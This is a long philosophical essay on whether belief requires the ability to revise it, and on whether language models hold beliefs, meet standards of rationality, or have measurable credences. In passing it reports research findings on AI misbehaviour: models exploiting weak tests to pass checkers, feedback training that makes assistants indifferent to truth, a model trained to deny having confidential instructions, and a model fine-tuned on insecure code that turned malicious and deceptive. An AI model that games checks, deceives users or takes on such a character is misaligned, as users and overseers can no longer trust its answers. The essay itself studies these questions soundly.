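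Sharon Ryan's counterexample is harder to deal with. The police have conclusive evidence that your friend, a kleptomaniac called Sticky Fingers, stole your most prized possession, but you are so fond of her that you cannot stop believing she is innocent. Ryan says that you surely ought to stop, even though you can't. Helton replies that the duty depends only on your mechanisms and skills, whereas what stops you is affection, which is a mental state. Similarly, someone who believes that 8 × 6 = 46 may be unable to correct her view of a restaurant bill while she believes it, but she still ought to. If you would still believe Sticky Fingers was innocent even after your affection had gone and you had studied the evidence for years, Helton thinks you would have no duty to change your mind.

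The difference between a state and a mechanism now matters a lot. It is clear for affection and for lesions, but less clear for cases in between. Suppose a man has ignored bad news about his friends since childhood. We could describe this as a set of attitudes that he might lose, or as the way his mind works.

Falling short of a standard is also different from failing in a duty. A child who cannot yet multiply may still get a sum wrong, and we can say so without implying that she could have got it right. Helton comes close to this distinction when she answers the complaint that rational norms never guide anyone's thinking. A norm, she replies, is "a measuring tape, not a whip". But a measuring tape can show that someone is too short for a job without implying that she could grow. If rational norms are only standards, Sheryl can have a belief that falls short of them. Helton can insist that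 the norm of revision is also a duty, and that people deserve blame for breaching it. Sheryl is then plausibly not to blame. But the more we stress blame, the easier it is to say that Sheryl has an excuse for her belief rather than no belief.

Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, accept that anyone who has beliefs ought to hold them rationally, but deny that having beliefs requires holding them rationally to any degree. They argue against a stronger view than Helton's, since she requires only that believers be *able* to revise their beliefs. But their position shows how heavily her argument depends on "ought implies can". Without that principle, we could accept every duty on her list and still count Sheryl as a believer.

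Helton herself raises a further difficulty. One could argue in the same way that people ought to form their beliefs on good evidence, and therefore can. But some psychological evidence suggests that people automatically believe whatever they consider, and only afterwards reject some of it. If so, they can't form beliefs on good evidence, and the argument would imply that they have almost no beliefs. Helton replies that a supposed norm with that consequence is not a real norm. The norm of revision doesn't have that consequence because, as the experiment on medicine suggests, people can revise a great many of their opinions.

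### The critics of 2015

In a commentary on the 2015 version, Neil Van Leeuwen agreed with the conclusion but not with this argument for it. In his example, Pam and Fritz say that their dog Ireland ought to come when they call her. If she ought to come, then she can. But their saying so doesn't show that she can, because she may be deaf, in which case they are wrong that she ought to come. Van Leeuwen thought that we should likewise find out what people's minds can do before deciding which norms apply to them.

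Helton replied that she does consider what minds can do. She says her argument gives a strong but not decisive reason to accept the revisability view, and that she would give the view up if it turned out that people could revise hardly any of their opinions. This answers the charge that she ignores the facts, but those facts show only that most human opinions are revisable. They don't settle whether a rare unrevisable opinion counts as a belief, so in Sheryl's case Helton still has to rely on the argument from "ought".

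The other commentator, Michael Bishop, imagined a double of Sheryl who has the same lesion and the same view about the market but, by luck, never comes across any evidence that it has moved. The 2015 wording covered only the evidence that a person actually has, so it allowed the double to believe that the market is on Fridays while Sheryl did not, even if the two were physically identical until the first flyer appeared. Helton agreed that this was wrong and changed the test to what a person would do if the evidence came, so that neither woman has the belief. The drawback is that Sheryl now stops believing at the moment of the lesion, before the market has moved, even though she says and does exactly what she did the day before.

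In Bishop's next example, he bets on two things he believes, then makes a side bet on a third that he can see follows from them. The third is so complicated that he can hold it in mind but can't revise his opinion of it. His younger, quicker sister makes the same three bets and could revise all three opinions. The revisability view implies that she believes all three propositions and he believes only two, although they bet alike for what look like the same reasons. Helton accepted this. She said the siblings make the same bets because they both treat all three propositions as true, which is a broader attitude that includes belief as one variety.

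When Bishop pressed her on what was left for belief to explain, Helton conceded that a belief guides action because it belongs to the broader group of attitudes, not because it is a belief. Its being a belief explains why it changes in response to evidence. When a man hears that his favourite Indian restaurant has gone downhill, he stops going because he no longer treats the food as good. He no longer treats it as good because he had a belief that could respond to what he heard. This is a large concession, because philosophers usually attribute beliefs to explain what people do. On Helton's account, knowing that a state is a belief helps us predict what its holder will do after hearing some news more than what she will do today.

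It is also unclear how much effort the ability to revise a belief can require. Bishop imagined a sportswriter who holds a mathematical claim that she could correct with 20 seconds' thought, or three hours', or ten years', or more than a lifetime's. If she must be able to correct it within her lifetime, she might have a belief at 33 and lose it at 34, because she no longer has enough years left to check it. Helton accepted Bishop's suggestion that belief may not always be all or nothing. In the online discussion, Schwitzgebel worried that a test allowing years of exposure to evidence might exclude very little. Helton kept the weak test and replied that a prejudice that faded slowly in response to evidence could count as a belief, but one that changed only through conditioning could not.

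### Delusion and religious conviction

Delusions look like the best real examples of Sheryl's condition. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, defines them as "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Those who count delusions as beliefs, as Bortolotti does, infer from this that beliefs need not respond to evidence. Their opponents conclude that delusions are not beliefs, because they hold that beliefs must respond to evidence. Carolina Flores, in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (2021), rejects the description that both sides rely on. She argues that people with delusions are able to respond to evidence, but that other factors usually prevent them from doing so.

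One of her cases is LU, a woman with Cotard delusion, who said that she was dead. Her examiners asked whether she had ever seen a dead person and how she had known. LU said that she had seen her grandmother, whose eyes were closed and who did not move. She admitted that she herself was moving and talking, and became less sure that she was dead. Within a week the delusion seemed to have gone. Another Cotard patient granted that a beating heart normally shows that someone is alive, but said that her own case was unique. She kept her belief, but understood that her heartbeat was evidence against it. Some patients deliberately avoid such evidence, which would make little sense if it could not affect them.

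Flores also relies on evidence from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which therapists help patients test their delusions against evidence. The therapy works for some patients, though its effects are mostly small to medium. She attributes the failures to masks. For example, a man with Capgras delusion, who takes his wife for an impostor, recognises her face but lacks the usual emotional response to it, so he has the same unsettling experience each time he looks at her. Giving up a delusion may also mean admitting that something has gone badly wrong with one's mind, which gives patients a strong motive to keep it.

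This is good evidence that many delusions are revisable. Flores infers from the variety of her cases that all of them are, but the evidence for that is weaker. LU's recovery is a single case, and delusions often fade in time anyway. When therapy fails, the patient may lack the ability to revise the delusion or have an ability that is masked, and the two are hard to tell apart if the masking is permanent. Even so, people with delusions are no longer clear real examples of someone like Sheryl, and the stubbornness of delusions can't by itself settle whether they are beliefs.

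In the 2015 version, Helton also discussed a person who makes a leap of faith, prays, goes to services and draws conclusions from God's existence, but could not give up the conviction that he exists, whatever the evidence. She held that this person does not believe that God exists. When readers asked whether anyone is really like this, she said she was not sure. One of them pointed out that people do lose their faith, for instance after the death of a child.

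Van Leeuwen thinks it also matters how people give up a conviction. In September 1977, a month after Elvis Presley died, Sam thinks he is alive because she has missed the news, and she plans to look up his concert dates. Terry has heard the news, rejected it and built a shrine. Sam will lose her opinion involuntarily as soon as she sees a newspaper, while Terry's giving hers up would be more like a decision. Van Leeuwen calls Sam's state a factual belief and Terry's a religious credence (his own term, unrelated to numerical credence). Helton's test is more lenient because it accepts both voluntary and involuntary revision, so Terry might pass if she could decide to follow the evidence.

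### Belief without the "ought"

Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, defends nearly the same requirement as Helton but rejects her argument for it. When a bee learns from another bee's dance where the pollen is and updates its map of the area, it is responding to evidence, and Flores thinks it has beliefs. But it would be odd to say that a bee *ought* to revise them, since nobody could reasonably praise or blame it. We can at most say that its map is better or worse. If animals have beliefs, Helton's duty to revise does not apply to every believer, so her argument does not cover every belief. Helton's own account of blame strengthens this objection, because a bee has no rational character for its mistakes to reveal.

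Flores starts from what we use the concept of belief for. Edward Craig had suggested that people have a concept of knowledge because they need to pick out good informants. Flores suggests that they have a concept of belief partly because they need to pick out attitudes that they can change by offering evidence, rather than by bullying someone or playing on their feelings. Saying that someone believes something tells others that they could reason with that person about it. This implies that the person has an ability to respond rationally to evidence, though other things may mask it. It can't imply that anyone could change the person's mind on any occasion, or hardly anyone would have political beliefs. But it must imply more than that evidence might change it in some freak situation.

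The requirement still excludes some creatures. Certain caterpillars find food by climbing trees toward the light. When experimenters put a light at the bottom, the caterpillars climb down and starve. They have only a mechanism that slows the legs on whichever side gets more light, and no belief about which way is up.

Schwitzgebel objected that we also use the concept of belief to predict and explain behaviour. Flores agrees, but replies that we use desires for that too, so we can't tell which states are beliefs from prediction alone. For most people, the two purposes lead us to call the same states beliefs, but in Sheryl's case they conflict. A friend who wants to know where she will be on Friday should say that she believes the market is on, while a friend who is thinking of showing her another flyer should not say this.

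Flores prefers not to count states like Sheryl's as beliefs, but is open to the weaker position that responding to evidence is typical of beliefs without being required of each one, just as flying is typical of birds even though penguins can't fly. Sheryl could then have one odd belief among thousands of normal ones. It would be much harder to attribute odd beliefs to a creature that could not revise anything, because it would have no normal beliefs for the odd ones to resemble.

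## Do standards of rationality apply to language models at all?

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the arational from the irrational, using a toaster and a person with contradictory beliefs as examples. A toaster is arational because standards of rationality do not apply to it. If it burns the toast, it is faulty but not unreasonable. A man who believes both that his train leaves at nine and that it doesn't is irrational, whenever the train leaves, because those standards apply to him and he fails to meet them.

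Suppose a language model says in one conversation that the capital of France is Lyon and in the next that it is Paris. Calling the model irrational implies that it has beliefs and that they are inconsistent. But the model may instead be arational, meaning that standards of rationality don't apply to it. In that case, the contradiction is no more a failure of reason than a disagreement between two library books.

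Davidson (2004), in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason". In an example he borrows from Freud, a man stumbles on a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home he starts to worry that it is sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and puts it where he found it. If he judges that the trip isn't worth the time, he is acting irrationally, but only because he has a reason to go back and what he considers a better reason to stay on the tram. Something without reasons could not act against them, so anyone who calls a model's contradictions irrational has already credited it with beliefs. We therefore need some other way to decide whether standards of rationality apply to it.

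### What a text predictor is supposed to do

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether standards of rationality apply to a language model depends on what its internal states are for. Belief aims at truth, so a false belief is defective even if it is useful. Pretraining adjusts a model to match the probabilities with which text continues. An internal state of the resulting base model works as it should if it helps the model do this, and its truth matters only where truth helps. For example, a base model should continue "People use only ten per cent of their" with "brains", although the claim is a myth. They argue that the same holds even if the model builds up a representation of the world, since a simple but false representation might predict text better than a true one. They conclude that a model with only this training has no beliefs.

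The same reasoning removes the requirement of coherence. People learn about a world that contains no contradictions, so if their beliefs contradict each other, at least one must be false, even when their evidence conflicts. A language model, however, learns from text by millions of people who contradict one another. If some biographies give a singer's birth year as 1950 and others as 1951, a base model that produces both years in the same proportions as its training text has learned that text well.

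One might question the inference from how a model is trained to what its internal states are for. Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors to survive and have children, but we don't conclude that a person's beliefs are correct whenever they help her to have children. Hearts exist because they kept animals alive, but their function is to pump blood. Similarly, a state that helps a model to predict text by keeping track of where Paris is might have the function of representing that location correctly. This reply works less well for popular myths, where the most likely text is false. The case against beliefs in base models is therefore plausible but not conclusive.

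### Making truth a standard

Most people use models that have had further training, which Hofweber and colleagues think can make a difference. If raters reward truthful answers, fine-tuning favours internal states that contribute to them, and truth becomes part of what those states are for. A camera could have the same effect by making a model's internal states respond to what is in front of the camera. Training text that developers chose for its truth could also have this effect, but text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

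That last condition has an odd result. Suppose two companies train identical networks on the same encyclopedia, one because it is accurate and the other because it is cheap. The networks could end up with the same weights and give the same answers, but under this condition only the first could have beliefs. Interpretationists will find this hard to accept.

Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise another problem, which they leave open. Raters reward what they believe to be true, so a rater who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward a model for agreeing with her. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a camera also shows only how things look, and that philosophers have similar worries about human senses. It also seems relevant that children learn a great deal from teachers who reward what they believe to be true, and we still count what the children learn as beliefs.

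A more serious problem is that raters may reward answers for qualities other than truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on human feedback can make assistants more likely to make claims without regard for their truth. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, with the facts about some feature positive, negative or unknown. They compared the assistant's claims about the feature with the facts and with an estimate of its beliefs, based on the probabilities it gave to the first token of an answer. If such training can also make models less truthful, Hofweber and colleagues are too quick to conclude that models fine-tuned on human feedback are fine-tuned for truthfulness.

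*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer training methods in which an automatic checker, rather than a human rater, scores a model's answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists proof checkers for mathematics, tests that run a program to see if it works, and database lookups for factual questions. A proof checker rejects a proof with a gap in it, even if a person would find the proof convincing. This comes closer than human ratings to making truth the standard. A model can still learn to pass a check without being right, for instance by writing code that exploits weak tests. Checkers also cover only a narrow range of what makes an answer good, and developers still need human raters for subjective questions.

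Even a model fine-tuned for truthfulness has first learned to match incoherent text. If it contradicts itself, we can't tell from its answers alone whether it has failed by the standard of truth or succeeded by the standard of matching its text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models on text whose incoherence researchers control. In early work of this kind, they found that a model's probabilities tracked how incoherent its training text was. They take this largely as evidence that rational standards have some influence on models, but we would expect the same result from a model that had only learned its text.

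They do not extend their conclusion to belief revision. They think standards for changing one's mind did not yet apply to the models of 2024, because it was unclear what would count as evidence for a model. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of human evidence, which includes what people learn from others in conversation. A chatbot gets much of its information that way. Their position is also hard to defend for anyone who accepts Helton's first premise, that every believer ought to revise a belief when she has strong, undefeated evidence against it. If a model has beliefs and can have such evidence, Helton's standard applies to it too.

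### Putting a number on a model's belief

Credences need to be coherent too. Hofweber and colleagues propose calculating a model's credence in *p* by dividing the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent. Suppose we ask a model whether a museum is open on Mondays, counting only "yes" as assent and "no" as dissent. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, the model's credence that the museum is open is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. We then ask whether it is true that the museum is not open on Mondays, and "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.45. The model's credence that the museum is not open is 0.45/0.90 = 0.50. The two credences add up to 1.25, but they should add up to 1.

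The definition deliberately allows incoherent credences. Hofweber and colleagues regard assenting to "not *p*" exactly as strongly as one dissents from *p* as something a rational believer should achieve, not as part of what credence is. A measure that made every model coherent could never show that one was incoherent. If the model aims at accuracy, Joyce's argument about people applies to it too. Credences of 0.625 and 0.375 would receive a smaller Brier penalty than 0.75 and 0.50, whether the museum is open (0.28 instead of 0.31) or closed (0.78 instead of 0.81).

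Keeling and Street (2024) reject this formula in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They agree that we can ignore irrelevant answers such as "triangle", but the formula also ignores "probably" and "unsure", which do express a view. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.04 to "yes", 0.01 to "no" and 0.95 to "unsure", the formula puts its credence at 0.80, although the model almost always answers that it is unsure. Hofweber and colleagues leave such answers out on purpose, so they can ask whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credences. That is a good reason to distinguish expressions of confidence from credences, but 0.80 is still not a believable credence in this case.

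A model's probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. Keeling and Street point out that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities, and nothing makes one of them the right question to ask. In the museum example, some of the excess over 1 might come from the wording of the negative question. Even between people, "no" in reply to "Is it not open?" can mean that it is open or that it isn't. We could average over many wordings, but Keeling and Street would ask why the average should be the model's credence. An interpretationist could answer that the average is the model's credence if it predicts the model's other behavior, which is how Smolin and Wilder tested their own measure.

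The credence also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. Halving the temperature would change the odds of "yes" against "no" from 3:1 to 9:1, and the credence from 0.75 to 0.90, without changing the network. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, typically 1.

Lying is a more basic problem, and it is why Hofweber and colleagues say they measure only "revealed belief". Suppose developers have trained a model to deny having confidential instructions, and it answers "no" with a probability of 0.99 when a user asks whether it has any. The formula then gives the model a credence of almost 0 that it has them. *Machine Bullshit* compares a model's claims in ordinary prose with its probabilities on multiple-choice questions. This comparison could expose a model that misleads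 people only in prose, but not one that misleads them in both formats.

### An argument that ChatGPT does not think

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether standards of rationality apply to a model. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, instead use those standards to argue that ChatGPT has no mind:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

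The conclusion follows, because if ChatGPT did think, it would be both rational and not rational. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain the premises in *How LLMs Might Think*. A thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with. The first premise is meant to hold for the most part, so it allows for the mistakes that psychologists find in everyone. Stoljar and Zhang defend it by imagining a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence. They say it would be better to conclude that it is not a thinker at all. Davidson and Dennett had similar reasons for requiring some coherence of anything with beliefs.

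Stoljar and Zhang support the second premise by distinguishing between words and the things they stand for. If ChatGPT had evidence, it would be evidence about which tokens tend to follow which. Drawing a conclusion about the city of Paris from that evidence would confuse the word "Paris" with the city. If ChatGPT's conclusions were also about tokens, its inferences might be correct, but it would be thinking only about tokens.

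This seems too strict. Someone who had never seen a map, but noticed that "Paris" almost always follows "the capital of France is" in books by well-informed people, would have good evidence that Paris is the capital. She would need to assume that the books are mostly reliable, but we all rely on assumptions like that. It is also doubtful that a model's evidence could only be about tokens. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the argument that, because a model learned to predict the next word, it does not represent the world.

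Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise instead. They argue that bad inferences are still inferences. A teacher who finds a faulty step in a student's work concludes that the student reasoned badly, not that the student didn't reason. Similarly, some lions have learned that they can safely attack a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed. If a lioness attacks when the sand is slightly too shallow and gets kicked in the head, she has still made a judgement, though a bad one. Since making inferences is a way of thinking, an irrational model would be a thinker.

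This shows that any one of a thinker's inferences can be bad, but not that all of them could be. Someone who makes one illegal move in a game of chess is still playing chess, though badly, but someone who pushes the pieces around at random and never makes a legal move is not. Stoljar and Zhang can likewise say that a supposed thinker whose beliefs never support one another is not thinking, because nothing would show that it was making inferences. Gottlieb and colleagues are right that irrationality implies thought, but Stoljar and Zhang can reply that no thinker can be totally irrational.

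### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues think that if models think at all, they probably think only by association. This would make them arational rather than irrational, though unlike toasters they would still be thinking. A person makes an inference when she concludes from last night's rain that the ground is wet. If hearing the word "unscrupulous" makes her think of lawyers, she has made an association, and she need not believe that lawyers are unscrupulous.

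Associations do not respond to reasons. A person who got sick after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel ill whenever she smells it, even if she learns that poison, not the fish, made her sick. The association will fade if she often smells lutefisk without feeling sick (extinction), and it can change if she comes to connect the smell with something pleasant (counterconditioning). Gottlieb and colleagues therefore propose that a step from one thought to another is probably associative if only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change it.

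They apply the test to four ways of changing what a model does:

- **Further training on text** is extinction. A toy model that has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously", but the link will weaken if it trains on the whole of Wikipedia.
- **Fine-tuning** is counterconditioning. If raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model stops producing it.
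- **Adjusting settings** such as temperature is not a direct change to any particular step. It is more like putting electrodes in someone's brain.
- **Chatting** is the hard case, because a user can give a model what look like reasons, and the model's answers often change to suit them.

They grant that models can learn something within a conversation and that this doesn't look much like association. For example, a model that sees 1 paired with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 will pair 4 with 9. But they argue that a fact can be someone's reason only if she believes it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, would be in its weights, which stay fixed during a conversation, so nothing a user writes can become the model's reason.

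Further training and fine-tuning would change the output of almost any network, including one that made inferences, so the fact that they work is evidence of association only if nothing else does. The whole argument therefore rests on the claim that chatting with a model does not change its beliefs, which assumes that beliefs must be lasting states. Suppose a driver sees a sign saying that the bridge ahead is closed, turns round, and has forgotten the sign an hour later. She believed the bridge was closed when she turned round, and that was her reason for turning. A model's activations might play the same role as her belief while the relevant information is in its context.

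If Gottlieb and colleagues are right, a model could have a mind and constantly contradict itself without being irrational. They leave open whether such a mind would have beliefs. On Davidson's view, it is hard to see how it could, because a belief about rain is partly defined by what follows from it, and in a purely associative mind no thought follows from another.

### Which premise do newer models put under strain?

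Stoljar and Zhang's premise that thinkers are by nature rational is a claim about what thinking is, so no new model could refute it. But better models cast doubt on their other premise, that ChatGPT would not be rational if it thought. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a range of models with well-known questionnaires on rationality and found a high level of rationality overall, especially in the larger models. Some of these questionnaires may have been in the models' training text, which weakens this evidence. Proofs are better evidence. Current models can write long proofs that automatic checkers accept, and each step in such a proof follows from earlier ones, which is what Stoljar and Zhang require of a correct inference.

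Stoljar and Zhang could reply that the proof is about numbers only for us, and that for the model it is about tokens. But this reply would apply however good the proofs became, so it would not depend on whether the model is rational. It would be an argument that models do not understand what words mean, like the well-known earlier one by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Stoljar and Zhang present their argument as different from that one.

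Gottlieb and colleagues have another possible reply. They warn that an ability can involve inference even if whoever has it makes no inferences. When we see how far away a tree is, our visual system solves a difficult problem, but we don't reason our way to the answer. Perhaps some part of a model does the inferring in the same way. The comparison is weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning, because it produces each step from text that includes the earlier ones, while nobody can read the steps our visual system takes. We would still need experiments to show that the written steps lead to the answer.

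Other philosophers disagree about what such performances show. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) concludes that models only appear to reason their way to the best explanation and are fundamentally producing likely text. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent.

Standards of rationality may also apply to a single model on some subjects but not others. Suppose developers use a proof checker to train a model in mathematics, and otherwise train it to be pleasant to talk to. By Hofweber and colleagues' reasoning, truth would be the standard for its answers about prime numbers, and contradicting itself about them would be irrational. If it prefers waffles to eggs in one conversation and eggs to waffles in the next, standards of rationality may not apply to that inconsistency.

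## What would hold the belief: the weights, the conversation, the character or the whole system?

A contradiction is a failure of reason only if one believer holds both sides of it. Two people who contradict each other are not irrational for that reason. So we can't treat a language model's contradictions as failures of reason until we know whether the same believer holds both sides.

The same answers from a chatbot can count as failing both requirements if the model is the believer, and as meeting both if each conversation is. Suppose Maria asks a chatbot whether the museum in her town is open, and it says yes. She pastes in a news report that the museum has closed for repairs, and the chatbot now says it is closed. At the same moment, in a separate conversation, the same model tells Tom that the museum is open. If the model is the believer, it seems to believe both that the museum is open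 and that it is closed. It also has not changed its mind, since Maria's report did not alter its weights. If each conversation is a believer, Maria's revised its belief when she supplied the evidence, and it disagrees with Tom's only because Tom's does not contain the report.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem. They point out that it arises even for someone who regards a model's beliefs as a useful fiction, because she still has to decide which outputs the fiction covers. The main candidates differ in what their opinions would have to fit with and in what would count as a change of mind:

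| Possible believer | What its opinions must fit with | What would count as changing its mind |
|---|---|---|
| The bare model | What it would say in any conversation | Further training on new evidence changes its weights |
| A running conversation | The rest of that conversation | Its answer changes after evidence enters the context |
| A character | Whatever else the model says in that character | Its answer changes on evidence while the character stays the same |
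| The whole system | Its stored notes, and its answers in all its conversations | Evidence changes its answers from then on, for example through a new note |

### The bare model

People who ask whether ChatGPT has beliefs are usually asking about the model, as Goldstein and Levinstein were. This is a natural choice because training stored most of what a chatbot can tell us in its weights, and all its conversations use the same weights.

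The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as the holder of the belief for three reasons, which Beckmann and Butlin set out. First, a model is a mathematical function, which need not be running anywhere. Second, it does not change during a conversation, which is also a premise of the argument from fixed weights. Third, when it does run, it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description fits it.

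Treating a particular piece of hardware running the model as the believer would avoid the worry about abstractness, but one conversation may be spread across several machines, and one chip can handle many conversations at once. A company may process Maria's first message in New York, her second in Texas and her third in California. The chip in Texas would then hold its opinion about the museum for a single reply, and might be generating the opposite answer for Tom at the same time.

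How much a model's behaviour varies depends on the subject. It will call Paris the capital of France in nearly every conversation that isn't fiction. Some variation is also desirable. A woman who thinks the museum is open, but would change her mind if she read that it had closed, is not contradicting herself. The answers to Maria and Tom could likewise come from one set of conditional opinions, on which the museum is open unless a credible report says otherwise. This makes the bare model look more coherent than it would if we simply counted its contradictions. But on this account the model never believes outright that the museum is closed, even while it plans Maria's day around the closure.

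### A running conversation

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to virtual entities tied to the memory of one conversation. He attributes only "quasi-beliefs" to them. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes *p* (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Like Schwitzgebel's belief*, the term leaves open whether there is any real mental state behind the behaviour. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has them too.

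Each time Maria sends a message, the software passes the conversation so far to some running copy of a model, which may be in another city. Chalmers calls this copy the successor of the one that handled her previous message, and he calls the chain of successors a thread. He compares threads to the characters in the television series *Severance*, in which one human body has a work self and a home self. If being the same person depends on memory and other psychological connections, as Chalmers is inclined to think, the two selves are separate people. A disagreement between them about the museum would then be no more irrational than one between Maria's conversation and Tom's.

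Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar view from interpretationism. They look for things whose behaviour we can predict by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. They think this fails for a whole model but works for a conversation, which tends to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue whatever goals its prompt sets. In a comment on pauldfr's blog, Goldstein worries that much of the talk about role play starts by mistakenly looking for one set of beliefs that belongs to the whole model. He also denies that a conversation's beliefs are only "as if" beliefs. He thinks beliefs exist if the best theory of behaviour needs them, just as tectonic plates exist if the best theory of geology needs them.

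Jonathan Birch objects that a conversation is too loosely connected to be one lasting thing, because only the transcript and the unchanged weights link one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he has overlooked attention. As a model processes a text, it stores lists of numbers for every token and uses them at every later token. When Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, processes the 101st token of a text, it draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). Each link carries 128 numbers.

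Some of this information resembles a plan. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern of activation representing "rabbit" had appeared before Claude wrote the first word of the line. Beckmann and Butlin accept that if someone deletes the stored numbers, the same model can rebuild them almost exactly by rereading the transcript. Birch could answer that the transcript and the weights therefore fix everything. But the plan shaped the line before the word "rabbit" appeared in the transcript, so the link between steps is richer than a reader of the transcript would guess.

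Some products switch to a different model in the middle of a conversation to handle harder questions. Chalmers thinks the same thread continues after the switch, while Beckmann and Butlin think one mind has replaced another. The new model cannot use the old one's stored numbers, so it has to reread the transcript and compute its own. It might then finish a rhyme with "habit" where the old model would have used "rabbit".

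Beckmann and Butlin's view fits the revision requirement better. Suppose that after a switch, the new model distrusts Maria's news report and tells her that the museum is open, although she has given it no new evidence. On Chalmers's view, a single believer has lost a belief for no reason, rather like the woman in Helton's example who fell off her chair and forgot what she thought about extraterrestrials. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, neither believer has changed its mind, because the second never thought that the museum was closed.

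Congdon doubts that threads are even this unified. He expects that two models alternating tokens would still produce a coherent reply, and concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the scale of single tokens. A believer that lasted for one token could hardly draw an inference or change its mind, so if he is right, that is a reason not to treat conversations as believers.

### Splitting a conversation into copies

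Even if conversations are separate believers in principle, they might all share the same opinions in practice. Smolin and Wilder tested this on two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and survey experiments whose results the model had to forecast. Each model reasoned about each case five times without having to settle on a number. The researchers then made five copies of each line of reasoning and had the model continue each one by giving a probability. This gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers per model in each area.

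All the copies for one patient had the same weights and the same facts. If their opinions came only from these, copies that shared a line of reasoning would agree no better than copies that did not. Smolin and Wilder measured the difference with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in answers to one case that comes from differences between the lines of reasoning:

$$ICC = \frac{\text{variance between lines}}{\text{variance between lines} + \text{variance within lines}}$$

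A value of 0 would mean that the earlier reasoning made no difference, and a value of 1 that it fixed the answer completely. The result was typically about 0.5. As an invented example, if the average answers for the five lines had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the copies within each line also had a standard deviation of 5 points, the value would be 5²/(5² + 5²) = 0.5.

In a second experiment, the models wrote 20 lines of reasoning per case, and copies from each line answered 16 questions, 3 about how likely something was and 13 that called for a decision. Smolin and Wilder used each group of answers to predict the other, with the same method as in their main study. Their predictions were better when both groups came from the same line of reasoning, sometimes much better. But answers from a different line about the same case still helped somewhat, which suggests that a model's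 opinions start out similar across conversations and then diverge.

This result is awkward if the model is the believer, because its credence that a patient is ill then depends partly on which words the software happened to pick. If each conversation is a separate believer, the conversations are like jurors who hear the same trial and reach different conclusions. The copies also had to reason further before they answered, so they continued to diverge during the measurement, which probably explains some of the variation within a line. Neither of the two models is among the most capable, and better ones may reach the same conclusion however their reasoning begins. A representationalist would also want to examine the inside of the network, since an argument for a high risk is likely to be followed by a high number whether or not anything believes it.

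### The character

A single conversation can contain more than one set of opinions. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) notes that chatbots can adopt an endless variety of personas, given suitable prompts. He has long described this as role play, and he adds that a model plays a whole distribution of characters at once, whereas an actor would play one. Congdon thinks this is a problem for quasi-beliefs, because a user can reverse them by telling the model to act as a villain.

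Beckmann and Butlin answer by distinguishing roles from personas. They define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise again and that makes sense as a character with its own beliefs and values. The clearest example is the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. Another appeared when researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure computer code. The model gave malicious or deceptive answers to 50% of their test questions, while models fine-tuned on secure code never did. Training on code is unlikely to have taught the model malicious opinions on unrelated subjects such as politics, so it had probably shifted to a character already available in its weights.

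Some evidence suggests that such characters correspond to regions inside the network. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the differences between the roles in Gemma 2 27B, but it took 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main dimension ran from assistant-like roles such as librarian to ghosts and demons. Long conversations about a chatbot's inner life can push it along this dimension until it says it is conscious. Chalmers calls the resulting character "Aura".

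Beckmann and Butlin edited only the numbers that the model had stored for its own past replies in a conversation with Aura, moving them slightly towards the assistant character. Before the edit, the model answered "who are you?" by calling itself a ghost in the machine 10 times out of 10. Afterwards, it called itself a language model all 10 times, although the transcript was the same.

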